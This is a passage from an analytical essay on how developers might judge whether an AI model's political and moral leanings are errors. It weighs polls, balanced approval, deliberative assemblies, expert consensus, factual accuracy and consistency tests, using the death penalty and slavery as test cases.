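Someone might defend a model's lean by pointing out that people who study moral arguments for a living share it. For *Ideological Diversity, Hostility, and Discrimination in Philosophy* (2020), Peters, Honeycutt and colleagues surveyed 794 philosophers, including students, through an international mailing list. About 75% placed themselves on the left, 14% on the right and 11% in the middle, perhaps because careful reflection leads people left.

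The rest of the survey makes that harder to believe. Among left-leaning respondents, 56% said they would at least occasionally prefer a more left-leaning candidate to an equally qualified right-leaning one, and 32% said a paper's right-leaning perspective would at least occasionally count against it. Right-leaning respondents were biased the other way, at 46% and 20%, but there were far fewer of them. Respondents were also more reluctant to defend an argument of their own if it led to a right-leaning conclusion. Philosophers can't be persuaded by arguments they never hear, so agreement in the field is weaker evidence than it looks.

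Peters and colleagues point out that this matters more in ethics than in most sciences, because no experiment can show whether abortion is murder. Philosophers rely on critics to find their mistakes, and people who share an assumption are less likely to question it. The survey does not show that bias caused the imbalance, since conservatives may choose other careers, and its respondents may not be typical. It also does not show that philosophers' arguments are bad. A model can still use an argument against the death penalty from a left-leaning department, but it should give little extra weight to the number of philosophers who accept it.

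### What a bad origin shows

A stance with a bad origin may still be correct. Joshi describes an experiment in which people read statistics about pet therapy and then learn that priming decided what most of them concluded. Someone who concluded that pet therapy works should become less confident, even if the statistics do support it. They should then look at the statistics again rather than adopt the opposite belief.

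A little arithmetic shows how much a debunked verdict is worth. Suppose a user is 70% confident that the death penalty is wrong and asks a model, which condemns it. The user's new odds are

new odds = old odds × P(model condemns it if it is wrong) / P(model condemns it if it is not wrong)

If the model would condemn the death penalty 90% of the time whether or not it is wrong, the fraction is 1. The verdict is then no evidence either way, so the user should stay at 70% rather than move to 50%. If the model's sources were slightly better than chance, so that it would condemn the death penalty 90% of the time if it is wrong and 60% if it is not, the user's confidence should rise to about 78%. A view that a model absorbed from other people can still be some evidence if those people had thought about the question.

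The debunking argument also applies to views that nobody wants to remove. A model's condemnation of slavery comes from the same kinds of text, raters and company rules that shaped its view of the death penalty. If that origin were enough to discredit a stance, the condemnation of slavery would be discredited too. Defenders of removing bias will reply that there are excellent arguments against slavery, whatever made the model condemn it. They are right, but independent arguments might also support the model's other stances, so somebody has to examine those arguments too.

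The midpoint between the parties also depends partly on political strategy. Joshi notes that parties have an incentive to link unrelated issues to build broad coalitions. If one party adopted harsher sentencing to win over a group of voters, the midpoint on punishment would shift, although nobody had learned anything about what criminals deserve. A developer who distrusts a model's stance because of where it came from has the same reason to distrust the midpoint. Declining to give a verdict is easier to defend, since someone who has lost their only reason for a belief should often suspend judgment. But if the model can go on to consider the arguments, suspending judgment is only a temporary position.

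There is some direct evidence that training for balance can improve a model's values. Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on roughly 1,000 political prompts, rewarding answers that were helpful and framed halfway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. They then tested it on a different task, using forced choices to measure how much it valued the lives of different groups. Before training, the model valued the lives of white people more than those of every nonwhite group tested. Afterward the values were much closer to equal, and the gaps between religions and between political orientations also shrank.

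This appears to be the closest anyone has come to measuring a model's moral judgment before and after balancing its politics, and the result favors the defenders. But the researchers tested only one small model, and its forced choices about lives may not predict the advice it gives. They also rewarded even treatment, which is itself a moral principle, so the model may have learned to apply that principle more widely. The result doesn't show how the training affected the model's views on slavery or its ability to weigh the risk of executing an innocent person.

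### Swapping the party labels

If a bad origin isn't enough to discredit a lean, it helps to know whether a model's verdict depends on the argument or on the side the argument seems to come from. Psychologists can test this in people. Joshi cites an experiment Cohen published in 2003, in which people's attitudes toward a social policy depended almost entirely on which party supported it. Participants denied that the party had influenced them.

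A tester could do the same with a model and an argument about the death penalty. The argument might be that courts sometimes convict innocent people and life imprisonment protects the public as well as execution does, so states should stop executing people. The tester would ask the model to judge the argument under several conditions.

| Change | If the verdict follows the argument | If the verdict follows the party |
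|---|---|---|
| Attribute the argument to a Republican instead of a Democrat | It stays the same | It changes |
| Add evidence that prisoners serving life often kill guards | The model finds the argument weaker | It stays the same |
| Use the same principle where it helps the other side | The model accepts it or explains the difference | The model rejects it without a good reason |

For the last change, the tester could use the principle that nobody should risk killing an innocent human being. This principle supports abolishing the death penalty, but opponents of abortion also use it, since people are unsure about the moral status of a fetus. A model may apply the principle in one case and not the other if it can give a relevant difference, such as the burden that pregnancy places on a woman.

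Several studies have used parts of this method, though apparently none has tested moral verdicts in this way. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate identical statements with different stated authors. In one of their most striking results, which *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) discusses, one model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the stated author was "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that such a person would be expected to share the Chinese government's position. Its rating seems to have depended on whether the statement suited its stated author instead of whether it was true.

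Simply removing labels is not enough, because a name can matter for reasons unrelated to its party. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) tested a model playing Spanish voters of the left, center and right. They read the same posts anonymously or under the name of one of three party leaders. On a scale from −1 to 1, the names of the Socialist leader Sánchez and the conservative leader Feijóo each lowered support by 0.10, and the name of Abascal, who leads the far-right party Vox, lowered it by 0.19. A tester who compared only Abascal's posts with anonymous ones would have mistaken a general distrust of politicians for part of the effect of his politics. Swapping the names separates the two. (The model was imitating voters, so this does not reveal its own view of Abascal.)

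A model may also recognize an argument's usual side from its wording, without any label. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in a small Llama model's internal activity that separates the parties. For a random pair of one Republican and one Democratic tweet, that direction ranks the two correctly about 94% of the time. The tester should therefore also rewrite the argument in the other side's vocabulary, for instance by presenting abolition as a limit on government power.

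The test should also include weak arguments and unclear cases. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave three models evidence about German and Dutch parties' positions on various issues. The models scored about 97% when the evidence was clear but between 80% and 86% when it was missing, vague or contradictory, and their failures shifted with the party labels. A model might similarly judge a clear moral argument on its merits but rely on party when the argument is harder to assess. The tester should also vary the questioner's politics, since models adjust to who is asking.

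If a model fails this test, we have good reason to discount its verdict, whichever side the verdict favors. Passing is weaker evidence that its verdict is sound, because a model could apply a principle consistently and still have absorbed it from a lopsided collection of text, or could overlook an objection that its sources rarely mention. The test can rule out that the model is merely taking sides, but a developer still has to ask whether the model's reasons are good ones.

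## Standards that rest on what people believe

A developer needs a standard for judging which of a model's political leanings are errors. One option is to base the standard on people's views, such as the middle of public opinion, answers that opposing sides both accept, the opinions people would hold if they knew more, or the consensus of experts. Researchers can measure all of these at least roughly, which is easier than settling who is right.

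Three cases help to test these standards. Slavery in 1858 shows whether a standard can be used to identify a wrong that much of society accepts. Slavery today shows whether the standard allows a clear judgment when one is plainly warranted. The death penalty is still disputed, and a developer might want guidance on it.

### The midpoint of public opinion

The midpoint is the median view, with half the public on either side. On a yes-or-no question, it is the majority's view. A developer could instead match the whole spread of opinion, so that a model asked 100 times would answer in favor of the death penalty about 66 times, matching the 66% of Americans who favored it in the 2026 Pew survey. Both versions need only a poll and a decision about whom to poll.

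That decision matters a great deal, as polls on the death penalty show. (The pollsters worded their questions differently, so small gaps mean little.)

| Country and year | Pollster | Support for the death penalty | Majority or larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1966 | Gallup | 42% | Opposed |
| United States, 1994 | Gallup | 80% | In favor |
| United States, 2026 | Pew | 66% | In favor |
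| Britain, 2014 | British Social Attitudes | 48% | Not in favor |
| Japan, 2024 | Japanese government | 83% | In favor |

A model that opposed the death penalty would have agreed with the larger group of Americans in 1966 and with only a small minority in 1994. Few people would conclude from such figures that executing a murderer is right in Tokyo and wrong in London. Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger agrees with Fisher and colleagues that a moderate position is not neutral.

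Nobody polled Americans about slavery in 1858, but the presidential election two years later gives a rough idea of what voters thought. Among those who didn't vote for John Bell, whose party took no position on slavery, about 46% chose Lincoln, 34% chose Douglas and the rest chose Breckinridge. The median voter in this group therefore supported Douglas, who wanted settlers in each territory to decide whether to allow slavery. By this standard, a model whose answers matched Lincoln's views would have had an antislavery bias, and one whose answers favored freeing all enslaved people at once would have had a severe bias. In Britain, which had already abolished slavery, the second model would probably have been close to the midpoint of public opinion.

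Almost all of those American voters were white men. Suppose a pollster had also counted enslaved people, who made up 12.6% of the population, and that all of them favored abolition. The total share in favor would have been

12.6% + 87.4% × (share of free people in favor)

Counting everyone in the country, including enslaved people, would have brought support for abolition to 50% only if about 43% of free people favored it, and surely far fewer did. In South Carolina, however, 57% of the population was enslaved, so counting everyone there would have been enough to move the midpoint of opinion to abolition. The verdict on slavery would therefore have depended on whether the poll covered the state or the whole country.

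Today the midpoint of public opinion is that slavery is wrong, but only because opinion has changed. The midpoint is a less reliable guide on related questions. In November 2024 about 53% of California voters rejected a ban on involuntary servitude as a punishment for crime. On the same day, voters in neighboring Nevada removed an exception allowing it from their state constitution. A model matched to local opinion would have to treat forced prison labor as acceptable in California and wrong in Nevada.

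### Answers that both sides approve of

A developer can also ask people what they think of a model's answer about an issue such as the death penalty, rather than what they think of the issue itself. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) calls his version of this idea maximum equal approval. Under this standard, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their view, and the percentage who say so should be the same on every side.

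Suppose a developer shows five answers about the death penalty to people who support it and people who oppose it, with these invented results:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for keeping it | 85% | 30% | 55 points |
| Argues for abolishing it | 30% | 85% | 55 points |
| Declines to answer | 35% | 35% | 0 points |
| Presents both sides | 66% | 64% | 2 points |
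| Presents both sides, with more on wrongful convictions | 58% | 70% | 12 points |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but hardly anyone likes it. The developer therefore first discards any answer if one group likes another answer more and the other group likes it no less. Both groups like the answer that presents both sides more than the refusal, so the developer discards the refusal. The four remaining answers form what economists call a Pareto frontier, where pleasing one group more means pleasing the other less. The developer then picks the one with the smallest gap, which is the answer that presents both sides.

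Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea with 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, including the death penalty. They adapted questions from Reddit, some neutral and some angry, and collected answers from five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write one-sided answers and answers that gave each side a short paragraph. Participants stated their position on an issue, read one answer without knowing which model wrote it, and rated how much they approved of it. The table gives average approval, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

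| Answer | Conservative side of the issue | Liberal side of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, ordinary answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
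| Grok 4.1, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People liked the two-sided answers nearly as much as answers that took their own side. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both groups. Grok's ordinary answers were about equally popular with both groups, but each group preferred the two-sided answers, so a small gap in approval between groups is not a sufficient standard. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, writing, "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side as well as their own.

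Under the equal approval standard, a model should describe both positions on the death penalty fairly. The standard can't be used to determine whether the model would be wrong to oppose executions if someone asked for its verdict, because it applies to neutral answers and does not assess the judgments behind them.

It also requires someone to decide who counts as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold, or perhaps ones that are consequential to many people, and thinks it may be practical to consider as few as three to five groups. Stray and colleagues suggest a more exact rule from voting theory. If a population of n people gets k sides, any like-minded group of at least n/k people deserves representation. The United States had about 31.4 million people in 1860, so with five sides a group would have needed 6.3 million members. The 3.95 million enslaved people would have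 qualified only if about 2.3 million free people shared their view. To qualify on their own, they would have needed a division into at least eight sides.

The definition does not require members of a side to have the vote, and slavery was plainly consequential to the enslaved. But pollsters would still have had to ask them, and enslaved people would not have been free to answer honestly when their owners could punish them for their answers. If pollsters had surveyed only voters, the winning answer might have described the positions of Lincoln, Douglas and Breckinridge very fairly and left out immediate abolition.

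If the pollsters had managed to include enslaved people, a vaguer answer might have narrowed the gap in approval between them and slaveholders, who would probably have disapproved of an answer that described how traders sold children away from their parents. Stray and colleagues expect the opposite pressure, because people will object to answers that mislead them or omit their side's best arguments, but they leave this for future research. Both pressures could exist at once, and the pressure toward vagueness seems likely to be strong when one side's position depends on other people not knowing the facts.

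Another objection is that treating unequal sides equally preserves the inequality between them. Stray and colleagues reply that their standard gives a small group as much weight as a large one. This improves on the midpoint, where a group that makes up 12.6% of the population gets only 12.6% of the weight. They also say that people often disagree about which side has more power, but nobody in 1858 could seriously have doubted that slave owners had more power than slaves. Finally, they argue that favoring the weaker side would drive the other side away and leave the public without a shared source of information. That is a serious problem in most disputes, but a poor reason to soften an answer about slavery. They accept that equal approval will not always be the right measure.

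The standard allows a plain answer about slavery today, since no large group defends it and Stray thinks questions without a real debate have a reasonable consensus answer. His treatment of fringe views makes this less certain. He thinks it is important to include the best arguments for a flat earth when the user believes in one, because leaving out the user's perspective would be disrespectful. If applied without exceptions, this rule would give a user who defends slavery a more balanced answer than other users get. Stray does not go that far, and he sees nothing wrong with building moral commitments into AI systems, but those commitments need a source other than approval ratings.

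### What people think after they learn more

Public opinion includes many views people have barely thought about, so a developer might prefer the opinions people reach after learning the facts and hearing the other side. These opinions are closer to reflective moral judgment, and researchers have tried to measure them both by bringing people together and by estimating them statistically.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, the best-known recent American attempt. In September 2019 the organizers brought a random sample of 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend. Participants read briefing materials that experts from opposing sides had checked, discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Before and after the event,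 they privately rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor), and they never voted as a group. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending, and their views hardly changed.

| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
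| Protect people brought to the country illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 → 1.8 | 7.5 → 5.7 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |

At the start, 26 of the 47 proposals sharply divided the parties. The parties moved closer together on 22 of these, but often because one side moved a long way and the other didn't. Republicans moved furthest on immigration, and Democrats on expensive economic programs.

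Deliberation moved participants slightly left overall but right on the economy. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average fell from 4.14 to 3.87, but on the economy it rose from 4.26 to 4.79. Judged by participants' views after deliberation rather than before, a model's left lean on refugees looks less like an error, and a lean toward bonds for newborns looks more like one. Making the model neutral on both issues would ignore this difference.

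Ten months later, most of the change had disappeared, and there was no clear lasting effect on policy views compared with the control group. The researchers reply that what matters for public consultation is what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable, since forgetting an argument doesn't refute it. But the participants could also have been responding to the friendly atmosphere of the weekend, and opinions that fade when people go home have not yet been examined much.

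The result of deliberation also depends on who takes part. Only registered voters participated, so the sample included no undocumented immigrants, although many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and brought those perspectives into the discussion. Virginia's House of Delegates is a harsher example. After Nat Turner's slave revolt in 1831, it debated slavery for about two weeks and then voted 73 to 58 against acting to end it. The delegates were politicians, not a random sample, and many owned slaves, but they did hear long arguments on both sides. Enslaved people, who had the most at stake, were absent. A fairer assembly in 1858 would have included them and protected them from retaliation, which a society that held them as property would never have allowed.

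People today would presumably still agree that slavery is wrong after any deliberation. America in One Room did not cover the death penalty, but since the 1970s researchers have studied how information affects people's views on it. In 1972 Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court suggested that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew the facts, except perhaps those who support it as retribution. Later studies partly supported his view. Information often lowered approval of the death penalty somewhat, but it had less effect on people who wanted retribution. The criminologist Robert Bohm found that students who took a course on the death penalty tended to drift back toward their original opinions in later years. So an informed public might favor executions less than the current public does, but there is little evidence that its members would agree with each other.

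### Estimating informed opinion from surveys

Political scientists can also estimate informed opinion without gathering anyone. They use a survey that measures both political knowledge and opinions, and compare well-informed and poorly informed people who are similar in age, income, race, party and so on. They then calculate what the whole public would think if everyone answered like the well-informed people in their own group.

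Suppose the public consists of two equal groups. In group A, half the members are well informed. Of these, 50% support the death penalty, compared with 70% of the rest. In group B, a quarter are well informed. Of these, 60% support the death penalty, compared with 80% of the rest. Actual support is 60% in group A and 75% in group B, or 67.5% overall. If everyone had the views of the well-informed members of their group, support would be 50% in group A and 60% in group B, or 55% overall.

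In 1996, Larry Bartels applied this method to six American presidential elections. He estimated that Democratic candidates did almost two percentage points better, and incumbents almost five points better, than they would have with fully informed voters. Scott Althaus later applied a similar method to policy opinions. In his estimates, better-informed Americans were more liberal on several social issues but more skeptical of large government programs, another mix of views that fits neither party.

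These estimates assume that knowledge causes the difference in opinion. If people who follow politics closely also differ in their friends or temperament, the estimated effect of information will include some of the effect of those differences. The surveys also mostly test knowledge of parties, officeholders and institutions, and someone can name the chief justice without having thought about what a murderer deserves. In the Pew survey, support for the death penalty fell much more with education among Democrats than among Republicans, so an estimate could depend heavily on how many Democrats and Republicans the sample included.

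The method could have gone wrong on slavery in 1858, though there are no suitable surveys to test this. Slaveholders knew a great deal about slavery, including its laws, its prices and how owners enforced it, so a knowledge test on the subject might have ranked them near the top. But information can correct people's false beliefs without making them impartial, and Rawls would have set slaveholders' judgments aside because they stood to gain from the answer.

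### A model retrained toward a simulated assembly

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to give a model the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who deliberate on public questions. They simulated the assembly with a larger Llama model. For each of 12,746 questions, the original model had to choose between two outcomes, and the larger one played six citizens who each voted for one. The team took the citizens' ages, occupations, incomes and other traits from census data and assigned each a party at random, with equal odds of Democrat and Republican.

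They then fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the votes. If p is the share of citizens who chose outcome A over outcome B, the cost of the model's answer is

cost = −p × log(probability of A) − (1 − p) × log(probability of B)

If four of the six citizens chose A, the training loss is lowest when the model chooses A two-thirds of the time. The model therefore learns how divided the citizens were as well as which option most of them chose. An additional penalty discouraged changes in the model's internal activity on ordinary text, to preserve its other abilities.

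On questions held back from training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The team also reports that the model's political bias fell visibly on a plot comparing models' policy preferences with those of simulated politicians. The experiment therefore suggests that retraining can shift a model's political lean, but the team does not give a number for the change.

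There are good reasons to doubt that it moved the model toward informed public opinion. The simulated citizens voted without discussing anything, so the vote was more like a small opinion poll than an assembly. Fishkin and colleagues note that when earlier experiments gave people information without discussion, opinions changed little or not at all. There were also only six votes, and if the public were evenly split on a question, six random citizens would still divide 5–1 or 6–0 about 22% of the time.

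The instructions also treated the two parties differently, telling the model not to assume far-left views when playing a Democrat and not to assume moderate views when playing a Republican. This probably moved the assembly to the right of a real one with the same party balance. A drop in the measured left lean is less impressive if the target leaned right.

Simulated citizens may also represent some people better than others. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) discusses a European project in which six language models predicted people's policy choices. All six did better than assuming that people always agree with their party, but they were more accurate for people who were liberal, young or college-educated. An assembly built from such models could therefore reflect a narrow range of people, which is the problem it was meant to correct.

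Later work has questioned whether forced choices reveal stable values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) took some of the statements that Mazeika and colleagues had used and made the main consideration in each one stronger or weaker. A model with coherent values should respond sensibly to such changes, but the models did so less well than the earlier results had suggested. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences between countries change with the deployment setting. A model whose choices between A and B match an assembly's may therefore give users advice that doesn't match the assembly's views. No follow-up appears to have repeated the retraining with real citizens, or checked how it affected a model's other moral judgments.

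Simulation has one advantage in the slavery case, since a developer could include enslaved people in a simulated assembly for 1858, in proportion to their numbers, without anyone's permission. But the model playing them would have learned from a written record that mostly excluded them, and they would still have lost most votes because they were a minority.

### Expert consensus and moral expertise

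Developers already defer to experts on matters of fact, so they might do the same on moral questions. They could survey people who study ethics and treat a model's view as an error if, say, at least 80% reject it.

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 75% said capital punishment is impermissible and 18% said it is permissible. A model that defends capital punishment would therefore be making an error if the standard required two-thirds agreement among philosophers, but not if it required 80%, and no fact about ethics determines which threshold is right.

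A standard based on consensus among ethicists would condemn slavery today, since nearly all of them do. In 1858, American teachers of moral philosophy were divided. Francis Wayland, the president of Brown University, condemned slavery in one of the country's most widely used ethics textbooks. William A. Smith, who was president of Randolph-Macon College in Virginia and taught moral philosophy there, defended it in a book of lectures published in 1856. A developer surveying such professors then would have found no consensus, or only whatever consensus existed in the region surveyed.

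Agreement among ethicists shows that a view is correct only if ethicists are right more often than other people, for reasons connected with their training. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral philosophers have advantages because they know how to spot bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and have time to think. These advantages are real. For example, a philosopher is more likely than most people to notice that an argument against abortion would also rule out the death penalty.

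It is harder to show that these advantages lead to better verdicts. People who know no astronomy can check whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer predicted it would. Nobody can check a verdict on the death penalty this way, and laypeople who try to pick the ethicists with the best judgment will tend to pick those they already agree with. When Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, the order of the dilemmas affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, and specialists in ethics were no less affected. The political imbalance that Peters and colleagues found among philosophers is another reason to give philosophers' agreement less weight.

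Moral expertise is still useful to a developer. People who have studied the ethics of punishment can explain which arguments have failed, what the best objections are, and where two principles conflict. Their expertise lies mainly in the arguments, so a developer can use it without knowing how many philosophers oppose the death penalty, and would lose most of it by looking only at that number.

### Legitimacy and moral error

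None of the hundreds of millions of people who get moral answers from a company chose it to judge moral questions for them, and many will disagree with it even if its answers are correct. They are more likely to accept a procedure that treats them as equals than a verdict from a company they distrust. Stray says that equal approval does not assume the two views are equally good, only that the people who hold them deserve equal respect. In his team's study, people who approved of an answer were also more likely to say that they trusted the AI and would use it again. These are strong reasons to use equal approval when deciding how a model should talk to the public about the death penalty.

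The midpoint of public opinion is weak evidence of what is true about the death penalty, because a whole society can be wrong. When William Lloyd Garrison began calling for the immediate abolition of slavery in his newspaper in 1831, most white Americans thought he was a fanatic. If the midpoint were the test of moral error, he would have been wrong then and become right once enough people changed their minds, even though his argument was the same. People who accept a moral argument don't usually think they are making it true by joining a majority.

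Each repair to these standards is justified by a reason that applies to slavery directly. Counting enslaved people improves a poll because their suffering matters to whether slavery is wrong. Deliberation helps because it exposes people to facts and objections, and excluding slaveholders from a panel of judges helps because self-interest distorts judgment. A developer who knew those reasons would therefore have a case against slavery before anyone counted the votes.

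Considered opinion can still be useful evidence. If a well-run assembly on the death penalty began evenly divided and ended 70% opposed, a developer whose model defends executions should want to know why. The vote would count for much more if the transcripts showed that participants had learned how often courts convict innocent people than if they showed that one persuasive speaker had gone unanswered.

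## Standards that rest on reasons and evidence

A developer who wants to know whether a model is wrong about the death penalty could examine the model's reasons instead of polls. The developer could check whether the model has its facts right, whether it applies its principles consistently, whether a reasonable person could disagree with its view, and whether it learned that view through a process that tends to correct mistakes. Philosophers and educators have worked on all of these questions, mostly without AI in mind.

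### Accuracy on the factual part

Most political disputes mix questions of fact with questions of value. Diana Hess, who studies how teachers handle them, separates empirical questions, which observation or experiment can answer, from policy questions about what to do. In an interview with the education magazine Kappan, she gives climate change as an example. Whether human activity is changing the climate is an empirical question with a known answer, but what to do about it is an open policy question. Under the accuracy standard, a model errs when its answer to the factual part conflicts with the evidence, whichever side the error helps.

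Tariffs show how far the facts can go. In 2018 the United States imposed a tariff on imported washing machines. The economists Aaron Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot later estimated that washer prices rose by about 12%, that manufacturers added about 1,800 American jobs, and that consumers paid about $1.5 billion a year more. The cost per job was therefore about

$1.5 billion / 1,800 ≈ $830,000 a year

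A model that says foreigners paid for this tariff is wrong. The figures don't prove the tariff was a mistake, but they do refute one argument for it. If the only goal was to help workers, the government could have given each of them a large salary for much less.

For steel, however, Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that after a year foreign producers were absorbing about half the cost of the 2018 tariffs, so a model's answer that domestic buyers always pay the whole tariff would also be wrong. Some people defend steel tariffs because they want the country to be able to make its own steel in a war. Economists can estimate what that ability would cost, and military planners can estimate how likely it is to matter, but neither can determine how much money a given amount of safety is worth.

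Moral claims often have factual parts. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), splits the claim that being gay is unnatural and therefore wrong into two parts. The first, that being gay is unnatural, is false in any ordinary sense, because homosexual behavior is common in other species. Evidence can't refute the second, that whatever is unnatural is wrong, but anyone who accepts dental anesthesia already rejects it, because anesthesia is unnatural too.

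An unjust society can produce misleading evidence, which is a serious problem for the accuracy standard. Buchanan and Powell point out in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that if a society denies a group education and confines it to menial work, its members get little chance to show what they can do. Everyday experience then seems to confirm the false belief that they are incapable. A model trained on text from 1858 would learn from many sincere reports that enslaved people were incapable.

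The remedy is to ask how the evidence arose and look for cases where the barrier was missing. Southern laws against teaching enslaved people to read explain why few of them could. By 1858 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, had published two autobiographies and edited a newspaper. The evidence against the prejudice was available, but a developer would have had to give it more weight than its share of the text would suggest.

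Accuracy is still not enough for sound moral judgment. A slaveholder who knew every relevant fact but did not care what happened to enslaved people would have been morally wrong without making a factual mistake.

### Swapping the groups

The consistency standard requires a model to apply the same principle when two groups trade places, unless the groups differ in a relevant way. Testers use paired prompts to check this by swapping political parties, and they can do the same with men and women, or citizens and immigrants.

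In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast episode, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes a double standard in the work of the 18th-century French thinker Condorcet. He argued that women should have equal rights immediately, because denying them violated their rights. He agreed that slavery violated rights too, but he wanted to phase it out over decades to keep the economy from collapsing and slaveholders from losing their fortunes. Anderson thinks this difference reveals a bias. Even if sudden emancipation was more expensive, as Condorcet could have replied, his plan put the expense on enslaved people, who would have worked unpaid for most of their lives.

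A tester can notice a double standard like this without first deciding how fast abolition should have gone. This makes consistency a useful test but a limited one, because Condorcet could also have become consistent by arguing that women should wait too.

A bigot can also pass a test of consistency. The British philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a Nazi so committed to his principles that he would agree to die if he turned out to be Jewish. This Nazi applies the same monstrous rule to everyone. Defenders of slavery had an easier way to pass. They answered abolitionists who quoted the Golden Rule by saying that it required a master to treat his slaves kindly, as he would want a master to treat him, but not to free them.

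But most real bigots, unlike Hare's Nazi, would not accept the same treatment for themselves, so they have to claim that the other group is different, for example less intelligent or happier in servitude. These are factual claims, which evidence can refute. Slaveholders wrote volumes arguing that slaves were better off than factory workers in the North. Anderson replies that enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south and asked to be enslaved. Requiring consistency makes bigots rely on factual claims, and requiring accuracy rules out the false ones, so the two standards together exclude much more bigotry than either does alone.

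### Questions on which reasonable people can differ

Teachers had to decide which questions to treat as open long before AI developers did. *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (Bertucio, 2016) describes three proposals for how to decide. Under Charles Bailey's "behavioral" criterion, a question is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. This would allow a California school's 2014 assignment asking eighth graders to consider whether the Holocaust happened, since some people deny it. Hess and her coauthor Paula McAvoy prefer a "politically authentic" criterion, because students need to be ready for the debates that matter in public life, even when some of the positions are irrational.

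The philosopher of education Michael Hand defends the "epistemic" criterion, which Robert Dearden proposed in 1981. Under this criterion, a teacher should present a question as open only if people can hold opposing views on it without being contrary to reason. The question of whether slavery is wrong would therefore stay closed even if a major party started defending slavery again.

Hand objects that a teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree teaches students that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument" justifies a belief. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, describes a second argument by Hand that rules out pushing students toward answers the evidence does not settle. If students become convinced when the evidence isn't decisive, something other than evidence must have convinced them, which is indoctrination.

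Neither argument is conclusive. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith point out that when a teacher sets a math problem and withholds the answer, students assume she wants them to work it out, not that there is no answer. Tillson agrees, and adds that a teacher can persuade students with good reasons even if other people can reasonably reject the conclusion. He still supports the criterion for what he calls momentous propositions, where getting the answer wrong does serious harm. For example, a doctor who knew that smoking causes cancer and never mentioned it would be failing patients who smoke.

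Warnick and Smith's point is weaker for language models. A student knows that the math teacher has the answer and will mark the homework, but someone who asks a model about slavery and gets arguments for both sides has no reason to think the model is withholding a correct answer. Hand's worry about false neutrality therefore applies to models at least as much as to teachers. In *Revisited* (2025), Hand surveys the objections to his original article and defends the criterion against one of them.

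It is harder to say who decides what is contrary to reason. Dearden used "reason" to mean the knowledge and critical standards that people have developed so far. This explains how a question can be settled, as questions about the far side of the moon were once people could examine it. But Bertucio objects that a society's moral reasoning can be poor, and that people today do not share standards for judging moral arguments. "Contrary to reason" would then mean contrary to what most educators think, and Hand's criterion would depend on counting opinions, the method it was supposed to replace.

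The philosopher David Archard had raised a similar objection. Hand replied that conscientious people are not usually confused and have agreed on many important questions, including which moral reasons are good. Bertucio finds this hard to believe, given the disputes over abortion, euthanasia and torture.

Those disputes are less of a problem for Hand than Bertucio suggests, because the criterion allows some questions to be open. People also agree about moral reasons more than they notice. Nobody on either side of the abortion debate thinks that being stronger than someone gives you a right to kill them. Bertucio's objection is strongest in borderline cases, where people disagree about whether the question is open. Dearden admitted that serious people can disagree about this, and wondered whether the outcome would then depend on who could enforce their view.

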